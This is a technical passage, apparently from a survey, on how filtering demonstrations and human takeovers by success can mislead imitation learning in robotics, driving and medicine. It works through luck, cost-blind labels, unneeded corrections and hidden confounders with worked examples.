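When few recordings reach the target, a larger share of those that do may have succeeded by luck, so the same small $\epsilon$ does more damage. The bound quickly becomes too loose to be useful. With one surprise per hundred steps, ten-step episodes and a tenth of the recordings reaching the target, it allows a shortfall of 12, even though no episode can earn more than 10.

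Two of the paper's counterexamples show the difference between falling short and getting worse. In one, a safe action always returns 0.99, a gamble returns 1 with probability 0.01 and 0 otherwise, and the behaviour policy picks each half the time, averaging 0.5. Only the gamble can return 1, so conditioning on a return of 1 gives a clone that always gambles and averages 0.01. This is far worse than the behaviour policy, but Russo's theorem doesn't cover this case because the label counts a return of 0.99 as a failure. If the developer instead keeps each recording with probability equal to its return, the clone picks the safe action 99% of the time and averages about 0.98.

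The other example has a true pass-or-fail outcome. One action succeeds 99% of the time, but the behaviour policy picks it only 1% of the time. The other action succeeds 1% of the time, and the policy picks it the remaining 99% of the time. The behaviour policy therefore succeeds about 2% of the time. Both actions produce the same number of successes, so the clone picks them equally often and succeeds half the time. This is about 25 times the behaviour policy's success rate, as the theorem allows, but only about half the rate of always picking the better action.

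The results on 2048 fit the second pattern. The outcome there is also pass or fail, and the recordings come from a mixture of an expert and a random player. Decision Transformer did not separate the expert's wins from the random player's lucky ones, so it won only 57% of its games, while ESPER won 81%. Filtering again would help, since repeated rounds converge on the best action that the first policy took. ESPER can find that action in one pass because it also uses the losses.

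That convergence result assumes one fixed definition of success. When an agent learns from requests for many different outcomes, repeated training can be unstable. Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues (2025) give an example, in an environment with substantial randomness, where the agent's success at reaching its goals jumps abruptly when the environment's probabilities change slightly. They do not claim to have fixed this, and their analysis does not cover limited data or imperfect networks, either of which could make the problem worse.

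### Labels that ignore the cost of failure

Lu and colleagues label each insertion as a success or a failure, so they don't need a pass mark that could be set too high. But with pass-or-fail labels, a package left on the table and a crushed package count as equally bad.

Suppose the overseer has two ways to free a stuck package. A cautious correction succeeds 90% of the time, and when it fails the robot loses a little time, at a cost of 1. A forceful correction succeeds 95% of the time, but when it fails it breaks something, at a cost of 100. Each use of the cautious correction therefore costs 0.10 on average, and each use of the forceful one costs 5. The overseer starts out using them equally often. Each round of filtering multiplies the odds in favour of the forceful correction by $0.95/0.90$, so after $k$ rounds its share is

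$$\frac{0.95^k}{0.95^k+0.90^k}.$$

| Rounds | Share of forceful corrections | Success rate | Average cost per correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 92.5% | 2.55 |
| 1 | 51% | 92.6% | 2.62 |
| 20 | 75% | 93.7% | 3.76 |
| 50 | 94% | 94.7% | 4.69 |

The success rate rises in every round, as the guarantee requires, but the average cost nearly doubles. This happens even though all the labels are correct and the calculation assumes unlimited data, because the label and the real objective rank the two corrections in opposite orders.

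A single round would hardly matter, because it raises the share of forceful corrections by little more than one percentage point. The damage comes from compounding, so the share stays at 51% if the same overseer keeps making all the corrections. Developers who watch only the success rate would see steady progress throughout. They would also find almost nothing wrong in the training data, because a forceful correction that worked did no harm.

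Whether the drift is a mistake depends on how much a success is worth. Per hundred uses, the forceful correction gains five extra successes but adds as much harm as 490 cautious failures, so it is the better choice only if each success is worth more than avoiding 98 cautious failures. That seems unlikely for freeing a package, but it might not be for restarting a stopped heart. The pass-or-fail label doesn't record this trade-off, so the developer has to specify it.

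They can do so with Russo's rule, which keeps each recording with a probability equal to its score. If the score counts only costs, and equals one minus the cost divided by 100, successes score 1, cautious failures 0.99 and forceful failures 0. The average score is then 0.999 for the cautious correction and 0.95 for the forceful one, so the filter now favours the cautious correction. From the same even start, its share rises to 73% after 20 rounds and 93% after 50. This filter keeps 99% of the cautious failures, which is right because the score now measures only cost and theirs is very low.

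Scoring corrections by severity can also make learning very slow. All scores have to fit between 0 and 1, so the scale depends on the worst accident anywhere in the data. If some other correction could cause a loss of 10,000, the two averages become 0.99999 and 0.9995, and it takes more than 2,200 rounds to bring the cautious share to 75%. The filter remains safe in the sense that it never moves the share in the wrong direction.

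The other difficulty is that the label only reflects failures that have already happened. An overseer who uses the forceful correction twenty times has a 36% chance of never seeing it fail, in which case every recording scores 1. It takes 59 uses to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. Where there are earlier warning signs, such as a high contact force, the developer could lower the scores of successes that came close to breaking something. The data would then reflect some of the risk before the first accident, but only for kinds of danger that somebody thought to measure.

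### One attempt is not a success rate

If an overseer tries a correction once and it works, its record is perfect. Suppose the operators tried easing only three times with the stuck package, and it worked every time. A correction that works just 37% of the time would still produce that record about one time in twenty. When a robot has cameras and moves continuously, no two takeovers are quite alike, so in a sense every correction in its data was tried only once. The clone has to pool similar cases, and how well it does this depends on the network.

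In a single round, this sort of luck introduces no systematic bias, because the number of kept recordings of an action is, on average, the number of attempts times the true success rate. Any one batch can still be unrepresentative. For the overseer who chooses equally often between corrections that work 90% and 40% of the time, there is an 11% chance that more poor corrections than good ones pass the filter in a batch of ten takeovers. A clone trained on such a batch would do worse than the overseer. Small batches can also miss good actions altogether. In a batch of 100 takeovers, there is a 37% chance that nobody tries the excellent correction that overseers use only 1% of the time. If the clone then produces the next batch, that correction may never return. Brun and Sun avoid this problem in their convergence proof by assuming that the update uses exact success rates.

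High pass marks leave especially little data to train on. *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* gives an example in which, after the start, only the recorded agent's choices are random. The better first move leads to a better result only if the agent goes on to choose well, which the recorded agent seldom does. The clone favours the worse move if the pass mark is low enough for many recordings to clear. Making it favour the better move requires a pass mark that at most one recording in $10^{H/2}$ clears, where $H$ is the number of steps, so at most one in ten billion for a twenty-step task.

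Some newer methods depend even more heavily on exceptional recordings. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?*, look up the highest return any recording achieved from the current state and request it. The agent can then combine the good parts of different recordings, which conditioning on one whole episode's return does not allow. This makes sense in a deterministic environment, where repeating the same actions from the same state gives the same result. Where chance plays a part, the highest return from a state may belong to the luckiest recording. Liu and colleagues also propose estimating a high quantile instead of the maximum, which depends less on any single recording but still ignores how badly the worst ones went.

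The obvious remedy for luck is for the developer to repeat each correction, say three times from the same state, and keep it only if all three attempts succeed. A correction that works 90% of the time passes with probability 0.729, and one that works 40% of the time passes with probability 0.064. The good ones then make up 92% of what remains, the same share that three rounds of ordinary filtering would produce in this one-step example. This takes up to three times as many trials. Repetition also strengthens any bias already in the label, so with a pass-or-fail label it would favor the forceful correction too. The extra attempts do reveal that correction's accidents sooner, provided somebody records them.

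Repeating a correction from the same state is hard on a real robot but possible in a simulator, and there the developer can go further and repeat the luck as well. Sakib (2026), in *Luck Is Not Skill*, did this with a small language model that handled customer requests in a simulated back office. Each call to a tool had a 25% chance of a fault such as an outage or an out-of-date reading. Sakib ran several attempts at each task under each of several fixed schedules of faults, then measured how much of the variance in outcomes the schedule explained. This *luck share* was 33–38% before training and 44–53% afterwards. (The rest isn't pure skill, because it includes the model's own random choices and how well they happened to suit the faults.)

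Comparing attempts that share a schedule removes the noise caused by differences between schedules. With a luck share of 35%, matching that precision with separate schedules would take about 1.5 times as many comparisons. Sakib then trained models with reinforcement learning that compares eight attempts at each task. Sharing the schedule raised final success under faults from 61.8% to 66.8% on average over three runs. But it missed the target for faster learning that Sakib had set in advance, and in one run the learning curve was slightly worse. A drawback of sharing is that all eight attempts can fail on a harsh schedule or succeed on a mild one. Just over half the groups with a shared schedule had eight identical outcomes, compared with about 13% of the groups with separate schedules. Sharing schedules is promising as a way to test whether one correction beats another, but there is little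 evidence yet that it speeds up training.

Language models can also give too much weight to one outcome when they already have better evidence. In *Lessons from Luck*, Nakayashiki (2026) gave 11 models 256 artificial tasks, each with a choice of two tools. In a log of at least 180 past runs per tool, the better one had worked 80–93% of the time and the worse one 50–70%. A model read about one further run, whose outcome Nakayashiki had assigned, and wrote a lesson from it. A fresh session of the same model then saw the log, that run's result and the lesson, and picked a tool for the next run. When the better tool had failed by chance, models with the resulting lesson picked the worse tool 11.6% of the time, compared with 0.4% for models that had an irrelevant note instead. The effect was much smaller when the log included a statement that failures were independent, and it was concentrated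 in six of the 11 models.

A lucky success of the worse tool, on the other hand, had almost no effect. That is mildly reassuring for a method that learns only from successes, but the experiment tested written notes and didn't train a model on them. The models also had the full log to correct them, which a clone lacks. An outcome filter also handles an unlucky failure differently, by dropping the recording rather than producing a warning against the good correction. Letting the writer conclude that nothing needed to change, and using the same instructions after successes and failures, together cut the rate of bad choices to 3.1%.

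### Successful recordings show too few unlucky states

Luck also affects which situations appear in the training data. Suppose the robot drops the package, and by chance it lands flat half the time and on its edge half the time. The robot and its overseer then succeed 90% of the time when it lands flat and 10% when it lands on its edge. Among 100 successful recordings, the package will have landed flat in 90 and on its edge in 10. The clone will still face the edge in half its attempts, because copying the actions doesn't change how the package lands.

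Russo gives the general rule. If $d(s)$ is how often the behaviour policy visits a state per episode, then successful episodes visit it

$$d^{+}(s)=\frac{V(s)}{\rho}\,d(s)$$

times on average, where $\rho$ is the overall success rate. States with good prospects are therefore over-represented, and states with poor prospects are under-represented.

This doesn't undermine the guarantee for a perfect clone. Within the recordings that show the package on its edge, each correction still appears in proportion to how often it was tried and how often it worked. But there are few such recordings to learn from, so a network can fit 90% of all the recordings well and still be poor at the half of its future attempts that most need skill.

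The occupancy ratio $M$, from the previous section's bound for imperfect clones, measures this mismatch by dividing the perfect clone's visits to a state by those in the successful recordings. (The main text of Russo's paper prints the ratio upside down, but the proof uses it as given here.) For the package on its edge, the ratio is $0.5/0.1=5$. If the clone reaches each state about as often as the behaviour policy did, the rule above makes the ratio roughly $\rho/V(s)$, the overall success rate divided by the success rate from that state. So $M$ is large when bad luck can put the agent in a state from which it seldom recovers.

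With an excess imitation loss of $\Delta=0.002$, the bound $\sqrt{M\Delta/2}$ allows a gap of 3.2 percentage points between a real clone and the perfect one when $M=1$, and 7.1 when $M=5$. To get the same bound at $M=5$ as at $M=1$, the developer needs $\Delta$ to be five times smaller.

The bound is often too pessimistic, since the largest ratio tends to come from states where failure is almost certain. If the package is already falling off the table, $V(s)$ is close to zero and $M$ is enormous, but the clone's next action hardly matters. The ratio is most informative for the difficult but recoverable states that corrections are meant for.

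$M$ is 1 for plain text, but it can be larger when a language model calls tools that can fail, as Sakib's did. Recordings of successful runs will then contain fewer outages than the model will encounter in use, and so fewer examples of how to deal with them.

Developers can fill the gap by collecting more corrections from the unlucky states, as Li and colleagues did. But their model then got worse from normal starting positions, so developers should add such recordings to the ordinary ones rather than replace them.

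## When overseers step in, and whether the correction made the difference

An overseer steps in when they decide a robot needs help, without knowing exactly what it would have done next. Their decisions determine which moments enter the training data. Once they take over, nobody sees how the robot would have done alone.

### What prompts a takeover

The most detailed data come from the pilot study by Teegavarapu and colleagues. Eight people with experience steering robots supervised the simulated arm on three tasks while it was learning. The 24 training runs produced about 2,000 episodes and 200,000 recorded steps, and people controlled the arm for about 40,000 of those steps. For each task, the researchers also trained a strong reference policy and a critic, which let them score the robot's and the humans' moves on the same scale.

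One natural guess is that people step in when they think they could do clearly better than the robot's next move. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, turn this guess into a formula for the probability of a takeover:

$$P(\text{takeover}\mid s,a_h)=\Phi\Big(Q(s,a_h)-\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\hat\pi}\big[Q(s,a')\big]-c\Big).$$

Here $a_h$ is what the person would do, $\hat\pi$ is what the person expects the robot to do, $c$ is the effort of stepping in, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts the difference into a probability. If a robot is moving quickly towards a jar at the edge of a counter, the person is more likely to step in when the jar is glass than when it is plastic, because more is at stake. In this model, leaving the robot alone suggests that its actions were good enough, so Korkmaz and Bıyık also train on the uninterrupted stretches.

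The pilot study doesn't fit this picture well. People tended to take over after the estimated value had levelled off or fallen over the preceding steps. The robot's latest move, compared with the best available action, was about as good before takeovers as at other times. On held-out data, a rule based on stalled progress caught 61% of interventions, compared with 45% for a rule based on single bad actions and 8% for random guessing at the overall intervention rate. But only 17.5% of the moments the progress rule flagged were interventions, so people also let many stalls pass without intervening.

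Overseers often wait a long time before stepping in. In *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) studied 3,585 corrections by 120 people, who watched a real robot arm put coloured shapes into matching holes and could push it off course by hand. Many waited until the arm had almost finished, and only 6.5% of the corrections came so early that the analysis excluded them as too sparse. A model using seven features of the arm's movement predicted the timing better than one using only the efficiency of its path. The paper concludes that people respond to the path so far as well as to the current state. That may be right, but both models had access to the whole path, so the comparison only shows that the extra features help.

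### What people do once they have control

Teegavarapu and colleagues scored each action by the number of steps needed to reach the goal after taking it, divided by the number needed after the best action. Ordinary demonstrations averaged 1.91 and corrections 3.16, where 1 is optimal. The same mistake raises this ratio more when the goal is close. Wasting four steps triples it when the goal is two steps away, but raises it by only a tenth when the goal is forty steps away. The average for corrections therefore does not mean that corrected episodes took three times as long as they should have.

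Their other measures also suggest that takeovers are clumsy. In 30.1% of takeover segments, the robot ended up further from success than when the person stepped in, and in 83% it made slower progress than it would have under the reference policy. The human action scored higher than the robot's in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections, depending on the participant. Some of this may be due to the controls, which couldn't rotate the gripper. The critic also scores each action as if the reference policy will take the next steps, so it may undervalue a move that makes sense only as part of the person's own plan.

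People often seem to have a different plan from the policy's. In the states where people had intervened, the fully trained policies preferred different actions, and the critic gave those actions values at least as high as the people's. Since the people and the policies both succeeded about 70–80% of the time, Teegavarapu and colleagues attribute the difference mostly to different ways of doing the task, such as grasping an object from the left or from the right. An outcome filter can't choose between these grasps because both work. A cloned policy may then learn a mixture of the two, which is fine if it commits to one grasp but not if it switches halfway.

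Deciding when a correction ends also takes judgement. *AutoIntervene* (Tang and Zhi, 2026) applies a true outcome filter, keeping only the operator's segments from successful runs. It compares two ways of deciding where those segments begin and end, using seven tasks for a two-armed robot. In one, the operator chose when to switch. In the other, a program gave the operator control when the robot's camera views or planned movements no longer resembled its training recordings, and took control back when they matched again.

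Each method had two rounds of training, with segments from five successful runs per task in each round. Working alone afterward, the policies trained with automatic switching succeeded 80.0% of the time on average, and those trained with manual switching 68.6%, up from 30.9% before the corrections. Automatic switching also took less operator time, 123 seconds per task compared with 180. Tang and Zhi attribute the difference to people keeping control after the robot is back on track, so that their recordings end with a stretch the robot could already handle, which dilutes the correction.

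The explanation is plausible, but the program set both the start and the end of each segment, so the experiment doesn't show which mattered more. Manual switching also did better on two of the seven tasks, though only by one run in 25. Returning control too early also causes problems. In a separate test, Tang and Zhi removed the check on the robot's planned movements, and the program correctly handed back control at 56% of valid opportunities, down from 100%.

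### Whether the takeover was needed

Success after a takeover doesn't show that the robot needed help. A Tesla driver interviewed for *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?* (2023) said, "You don't know if it would have turned itself because you intervened."

Suppose an operator takes over 100 times, and the robot would have succeeded alone in 80 of those cases. The operator rescues 10 of the 20 runs that would have failed, but causes 4 of the other 80 to fail.

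| | Robot would have succeeded alone | Robot would have failed alone | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success after takeover | 76 | 10 | 86 |
| Failure after takeover | 4 | 10 | 14 |

The developer sees only the totals on the right. The filter keeps 86 corrections, but taking over made the difference in just 10 of them and raised the number of successes only from 80 to 86. If the operator had spoiled 12 good runs instead of 4, taking over would have lowered successes to 78. The developer would still have 78 successful corrections to train on, and none of them would look wrong.

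A clone trained only on takeover segments learns to do what the operator did in those states, even if the robot's own way was better. Adding successful uninterrupted runs lets the filter compare them with the takeovers, but the comparison is unfair if operators step in mainly on harder cases.

An experiment can measure unneeded corrections directly if the researchers set the robot's actions in advance. Wang, Wang and colleagues did this in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025), with 60 people and the same shape-sorting task. Each person watched 64 attempts by a robot set to succeed in either 75% or 25% of them. The participants believed that the robot was learning from them and that they would earn more for each success. In fact the robot followed planned paths, so the researchers knew how every attempt would have ended without a correction.

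| | Robot set to succeed 75% of the time | Robot set to succeed 25% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected, though it would have succeeded | 9.8% | 2.0% |
| Not corrected, though it was going to fail | 2.8% | 11.3% |

The first row gives a share of the attempts that were going to succeed, and the second a share of those that were going to fail. For each person, the better robot had 48 attempts that were going to succeed and 16 that were going to fail, so the averages imply about 4.7 unneeded corrections and 15.6 needed ones. That makes nearly a quarter of its corrections unneeded, compared with under 1% for the worse robot. People varied a great deal, and a few who intervened constantly could account for much of the better robot's share. Still, the pattern suggests that as training improves a robot, a growing share of its corrections may be unnecessary.

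Wang and colleagues had predicted the opposite. They suggest that people hold a capable robot to a higher standard and are more forgiving of a poor one. The result also fits poorly with Korkmaz and Bıyık's formula, in which expecting more of the robot makes a takeover less likely, unless stepping in also feels like less effort when it is seldom needed.

An unneeded correction can still be a reasonable decision, since someone who sees an oncoming car can't wait to find out whether the software will react. It can also be useful training data. Wang and colleagues argue that missed corrections do more harm, because an unneeded correction usually still shows a right way to do the task, whereas a learner may treat the lack of a correction as approval of a failure. An outcome filter helps with missed corrections by removing runs that fail because nobody stepped in.

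### The mistake before the rescue

Developers who keep whole episodes, as Lu and colleagues do, also train the robot on the mistake that led to the rescue. Suppose the robot slips in 20% of its attempts. Without an overseer, it fails whenever it slips and succeeds in 95% of the attempts without a slip. Keeping only the successful unassisted attempts removes every slip from the training data, so a robot that imitates them perfectly never slips and succeeds 95% of the time.

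If an overseer now rescues 90% of the slips, the filter keeps 76 clean episodes and 18 with a slip out of every 100 attempts. Slips make up 19% of the kept episodes, so with these rescues the filter barely lowers the share of slips. A clone of these episodes that can perform the rescue only half the time succeeds in 86% of its attempts. That is better than the 76% the robot managed alone before training, but worse than the clone of its unassisted successes.

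Critics trained on such episodes have the same problem. *ReF-HIL* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a human recovery can raise the estimated value of the mistakes that made it necessary. *ROVE* reports that a critic trained on average returns gives noisy estimates when rescued and failed runs are mixed.

Tang and Zhi start each training segment at the takeover to avoid imitating the mistake. These segments contain no examples of reaching that point properly, so Tang and Zhi mix them with earlier training data. Luo and colleagues keep the robot's last actions before the takeover, but train the critic to rank up to ten of them, about a second's worth, below the actions that a policy learned from successful human control would have taken.

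*Learning from Mistakes* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also looks back one second before the takeover, in simulated driving. No expert was steering during that second, so there is no correct steering to copy. Instead, the model is trained to write a warning suited to the coming takeover, such as to stop now to avoid a collision, and this written output guides its driving. The full method, which includes a second stage of reinforcement learning, increased the average time to collision by 11.76% over the starting model.

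A fixed window is a guess about when the mistake began. If people step in only after progress has stalled for a while, the decisive error may have happened several seconds earlier, and the method will penalise the harmless movements that followed it. If the takeover was unnecessary, there was no mistake, and the method penalises good actions.

### Success rates with the overseer still present

The filter uses the success rate of the robot and overseer together, which can rank the robot's own actions in the wrong order. Suppose the robot can begin a task with a fast move or a careful one. Alone, it fails 40% of the time after the fast move and 10% of the time after the careful one. But the fast move fails early and in plain view, so the overseer rescues 95% of those failures. The careful move fails late, when there is little left to do, and the overseer rescues only 20%. With solo success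 rate $p$ and rescue rate $r$, the success rate in the recordings is

$$p+(1-p)\,r,$$

which gives $0.60+0.40\times0.95=0.98$ for the fast move and $0.90+0.10\times0.20=0.92$ for the careful one. Filtering therefore shifts the policy towards the move that is much worse without help. The rescue rate for the fast move would have to fall below 80% before the filter favoured the careful one.

As with the forceful corrections, one round of filtering and retraining the robot does little damage, but the shift compounds if the developer keeps repeating the process with the same overseer.

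| Rounds | Share of fast moves | Success with overseer | Success alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 95.0% | 75.0% |
| 1 | 52% | 95.1% | 74.5% |
| 20 | 78% | 96.7% | 66.6% |
| 50 | 96% | 97.8% | 61.2% |

The recorded success rate rises in every round while the robot gets steadily worse at working alone. One warning sign in the recordings is that the overseer has to step in more often, in 25% of runs at the start and 39% by the last row. The developer could see the problem directly by testing the robot without help, as Tang and Zhi did.

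The table assumes that the robot never learns to perform the rescue. If it could copy the rescue perfectly, it would succeed 98% of the time after a fast move, and the filter would be right. The filter would also be right if the robot always had the same overseer. The error comes from measuring success with the overseer's help when the robot will later act without it. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, prove a more general version of this for reinforcement learning, where values learned from the actions actually carried out describe the policy with its overrides still in place.

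A simple fix is to count any rescued run as a failure when training the robot's own actions. The labels would then be 60% for the fast move and 90% for the careful one, which ranks them correctly. But this treats every takeover as proof that the robot was about to fail. Suppose the careful move passes close to a glass, and a nervous operator interrupts half of the runs that would have gone well. Its label falls to 45%, and the fast move is again rated higher.

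### Replaying the moment without the takeover

The developer needs to know the *counterfactual outcome*, which is what would have happened if the overseer had acted differently or not at all. One way to estimate it is to restore the moment of the takeover in a simulator and let the robot continue without the overseer.

Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, did this for self-driving cars that covered 6.1 million miles around Phoenix in 2019 with trained operators at the wheel. Their method has three steps:

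1. The simulator starts from the car's position, speed and acceleration at the takeover. It feeds the recorded sensor data to the same version of the driving software and continues for a few seconds.
2. A check looks for any overlap between the simulated car and the recorded paths of other road users.
3. If there is an overlap, a model of how people brake and swerve replaces the other road user's recorded path, since that person would probably have reacted to the car.

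The third step matters when, for example, the software would have slowed for a pedestrian but the operator kept the car moving. The driver behind had no reason to brake in the real event, so replaying that driver's recorded path would produce a false collision.

In more than 99.9% of takeovers, there was no contact in a simulation that left the software in control. The count includes every time automated driving ended, which very rarely had anything to do with safety, so it doesn't show that the operators were nearly always wrong to step in. In 27 takeovers, the car avoided contact on the road but not in the simulation. In two others, a real collision followed the takeover, but the simulated collision was moderately worse. An outcome filter would discard both corrections as failures, although they apparently helped.

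Schwall and colleagues acknowledge that some of the simulated collisions might never have happened, and that some takeovers that looked unneeded might have prevented a crash with a distracted driver. Their models of other people give one fixed response to each situation instead of a range. In one simulated head-on collision, they assumed that a driver on the wrong side of the road would not swerve, because that driver seemed badly impaired or tired. Because the simulations cover only a few seconds, a takeover that prevented trouble a minute later would count as unneeded. Waymo used the results to measure safety and test new software, and the paper doesn't describe using them to choose which corrections to imitate.

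*Discovering Avoidable Planner Failures of Autonomous Vehicles using Counterfactual Analysis* (2020) addresses a related but slightly different question in driving, whether a modified planner could have avoided a simulated failure. It restarts the simulation only one reaction time before the failure, because going back further could produce a completely different run.

Gao and colleagues train their driving model in two-second simulations that reconstruct takeover moments. The other road users repeat their recorded movements whatever the simulated car does, so none of them brake in response to it. The score also penalises distance from the expert's path, so a different but equally safe manoeuvre loses points. This may be a good way to train a driving model, but it doesn't establish whether the takeover was needed. The expert in their experiments is a program, and one of its triggers is a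 collision predicted within a second at constant speed. It would therefore take over even if the model was just about to brake.

Newer systems use learned models to predict what would follow each possible action. *XMind* (2026), which describes a driving system that stores such predictions for later decisions, notes that predicting the future under actions the car didn't take remains hard in recent work.

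Robotics offers less evidence so far on whether a correction made the difference. Teegavarapu and colleagues came close by comparing human and robot actions, but they relied on a critic's estimate and didn't let the robot continue to see what happened. Li and colleagues avoided part of the problem by starting their corrections from moments around earlier failures, so they knew the robot had failed from there at least once.

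One replay may not be enough, since chance can also affect how it ends. If a robot succeeds 86% of the time with a correction and 80% without it, a developer needs roughly 600 replays of each case to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. That is feasible in a simulator but hardly on a real arm. Larger differences take far fewer. For the fast move, which succeeds 98% of the time with the overseer and only 60% without, about fifteen replays of each would usually be enough.

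## When the overseer knows something the learner does not

An operator who feels that a package is firmly stuck may pull harder than usual. If the recording contains only camera images, it shows the learner the pull but not the reason for it. How firmly the package is stuck affects both which correction the operator chooses and whether it works. A hidden factor that affects both the choice and the outcome is called a *confounder*.

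A causal diagram of this situation has three arrows. One runs from the correction to the result and represents the effect the developer wants to learn. The other two run from the difficulty to the correction and to the result, so a correction and a result can be correlated in the recordings even if the correction did nothing. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a driving example in which a learner studies drone footage that doesn't record a tail light. Cloning the expert driver then no longer guarantees the expert's performance.

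### A filter that makes the clone worse

Suppose an overseer handles 1,000 easy cases and 1,000 hard ones that look identical on camera. The overseer can tell them apart and uses a gentle correction in 90% of the easy cases and a forceful one in 90% of the hard cases. All failures are equally bad.

| | Successes in easy cases | Successes in hard cases | All successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle correction | 810 of 900 (90%) | 40 of 100 (40%) | 850 of 1,000 (85%) |
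| Forceful correction | 95 of 100 (95%) | 540 of 900 (60%) | 635 of 1,000 (63.5%) |

The forceful correction works better in both easy and hard cases, but it looks far worse overall because the overseer uses it mostly on hard cases. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox.

A learner that can't see a case's difficulty has to use the same mixture of corrections on every case. It therefore uses the gentle correction equally often on easy and hard cases, with a success rate of 65%, compared with 77.5% for the forceful one.

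| Policy | Share of gentle corrections | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer, who sees the difficulty | 50% | 74.25% |
| Clone of all corrections | 50% | 71.25% |
| Clone of successful corrections | 57.2% | 70.3% |
| Always forceful | 0% | 77.5% |

Cloning every correction lowers the success rate by three percentage points, because the clone no longer matches the correction to the case. Filtering lowers it by almost another point by moving the clone towards the gentle correction, and more data would not change that. A developer who trusted the success rates in the recordings would expect the filtered clone to succeed 75.8% of the time.

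The improvement guarantee fails here because Russo assumes that the behaviour policy chooses each action from the recorded state alone, but this overseer also used the difficulty. If the recorded state included the difficulty, the guarantee would hold, and the filtered clone would succeed 74.6% of the time, slightly more than the overseer.

In the notation of causal inference, $P(\text{success}\mid s,a)$ is the success rate in recordings where someone chose action $a$, and $P(\text{success}\mid s,do(a))$ is the rate if the learner simply carries out $a$. The filter uses the first, but the clone's performance depends on the second. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) explains that looking only at recordings of one action also changes the mix of hidden factors. In this example, 90% of the gentle recordings come from easy cases, but only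 half of the clone's gentle corrections will.

The filter starts to favour the gentle correction once the overseer matches corrections to difficulty in more than about 65% of cases, so the overseer doesn't have to be very discerning.

Huang, Bo and Zhang (2026), in *Counterfactual Rollouts for Offline Contrastive Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, measured a similar failure in simulation. A demonstrator has to reach a goal by a short corridor beside lava or by a safe route three times as long. Wind sometimes makes the corridor deadly, but the demonstrator sees the wind and waits until it is safe to move. The learner sees only demonstrations that reached the goal, mostly by the corridor, plus a separate set of bad places to end up. Four methods that ignored the hidden wind all succeeded less than 60% of the time. Three of them settled on the corridor and scored 51.3%.

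In a second maze, the short route crosses three patches of swamp, each of which traps the agent with probability 0.3. A learner that takes this route without being able to see the swamp should get through about $0.7^3\approx34\%$ of the time. Three methods, including a form of cloning, scored 34.7%. They had copied the demonstrator's route without the information that made it safe. These experiments use whole demonstrations rather than takeovers, but a learner trained on takeovers has the same problem.

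### How selecting successes distorts the picture

In the package example, the filter favors the corrections that succeed more often within each level of difficulty. Gentle corrections make up 90% of all easy recordings but 89.5% of the successful ones, and 10% of all hard recordings but 6.9% of the successful ones. But easy cases succeed more often, so they rise from half of all recordings to 61% of the successful ones. A learner that can't see the difficulty therefore learns a mix of corrections weighted toward easy cases. If the developer reweighted the successes so that easy and hard cases counted equally, the clone would succeed 71.5% of the time, slightly more often than a clone trained on all the recordings.

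Keeping only the successes can also create a correlation between two independent causes. Suppose the overseer chooses each correction by coin toss, so the choice is unrelated to difficulty across all 2,000 cases. But among the successes, the forceful correction appears in 60% of the hard cases and only 51% of the easy ones, because hard cases seldom succeed without it. Someone who had only the successful recordings might conclude that the overseer deliberately used the forceful correction more often in hard cases.

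That false impression of the overseer doesn't harm a clone that can see the difficulty, because the clone learns to use force more often where force helps most. Problems arise when a learner relies on such a link and the conditions behind it change, or when a method needs the two causes to be independent.

In causal inference, a common effect of two causes, such as success in this example, is called a *collider*. Looking only at cases where a collider has a particular value can make its causes correlated. A learner's own inputs can also include a collider. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (Tagor, Li and Bareinboim, 2026) describes a simulated ant-like robot whose compass reading depends on both its true heading, which the learner can't see, and a hidden wind. The expert steers by the heading. Suppose the compass tends to point east when an eastward gust makes the expert turn right. A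 clone may learn to turn right whenever the compass points east, and it will then steer into walls when the wind pattern changes.

The remedy is to leave the compass out of the learner's inputs. Tagor and colleagues use a causal diagram to work out which inputs are safe, and their two methods reached about 90% of the expert's success rate on average. Methods that used every input mostly failed. But the researchers knew the diagram because they had built the hidden factors into the tasks. On a real robot, someone would have to draw the diagram, and if they missed an arrow, they might keep the wrong input.

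### Treatments for the sickest patients

Doctors tend to give the strongest treatments to the sickest patients, so a treatment that saves lives can have a worse survival record than a weaker one. Epidemiologists call this *confounding by indication*, because the reason for giving the treatment, its indication, also predicts how well the patient will do. Comparing the gentle and forceful corrections raises the same problem on a small scale.

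In *Reinforced Sequential Decision-Making for Sepsis Treatment*, Tamboli, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a cloning baseline on hospital records of only those patients who survived sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Every four hours, the model chose one of 25 combinations of intravenous fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure. Its estimated survival rate was 43.5%, compared with 97.4% for their own method, which also learned to avoid the treatment sequences of patients who died.

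These figures are weak evidence about real patients. A trained classifier estimated who would have survived, and the same classifier guided the training of the winning method. Survivors also greatly outnumbered deaths in the original records, so it would be surprising if more than half of patients really died when their treatment imitated what survivors received. Learning from deaths doesn't remove the confounding either. If the records omit some of what made a patient look ill to the doctor, strong drugs will be over-represented among the deaths even when they helped.

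Perera, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Smart Imitator*, object to treating every action as good if the patient survived and bad if the patient died. Their method uses clinical rules to pick out individual decisions with clear, immediate bad effects. On sepsis, it lowered estimated mortality by 19.6% compared with the best alternative. Judging each step is more precise than judging a whole hospital stay, but it doesn't solve the problem of hidden severity. A doctor who gives a strong drug because a patient is starting to decline may still appear to have caused the decline.

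### Cues that disappear when the overseer leaves

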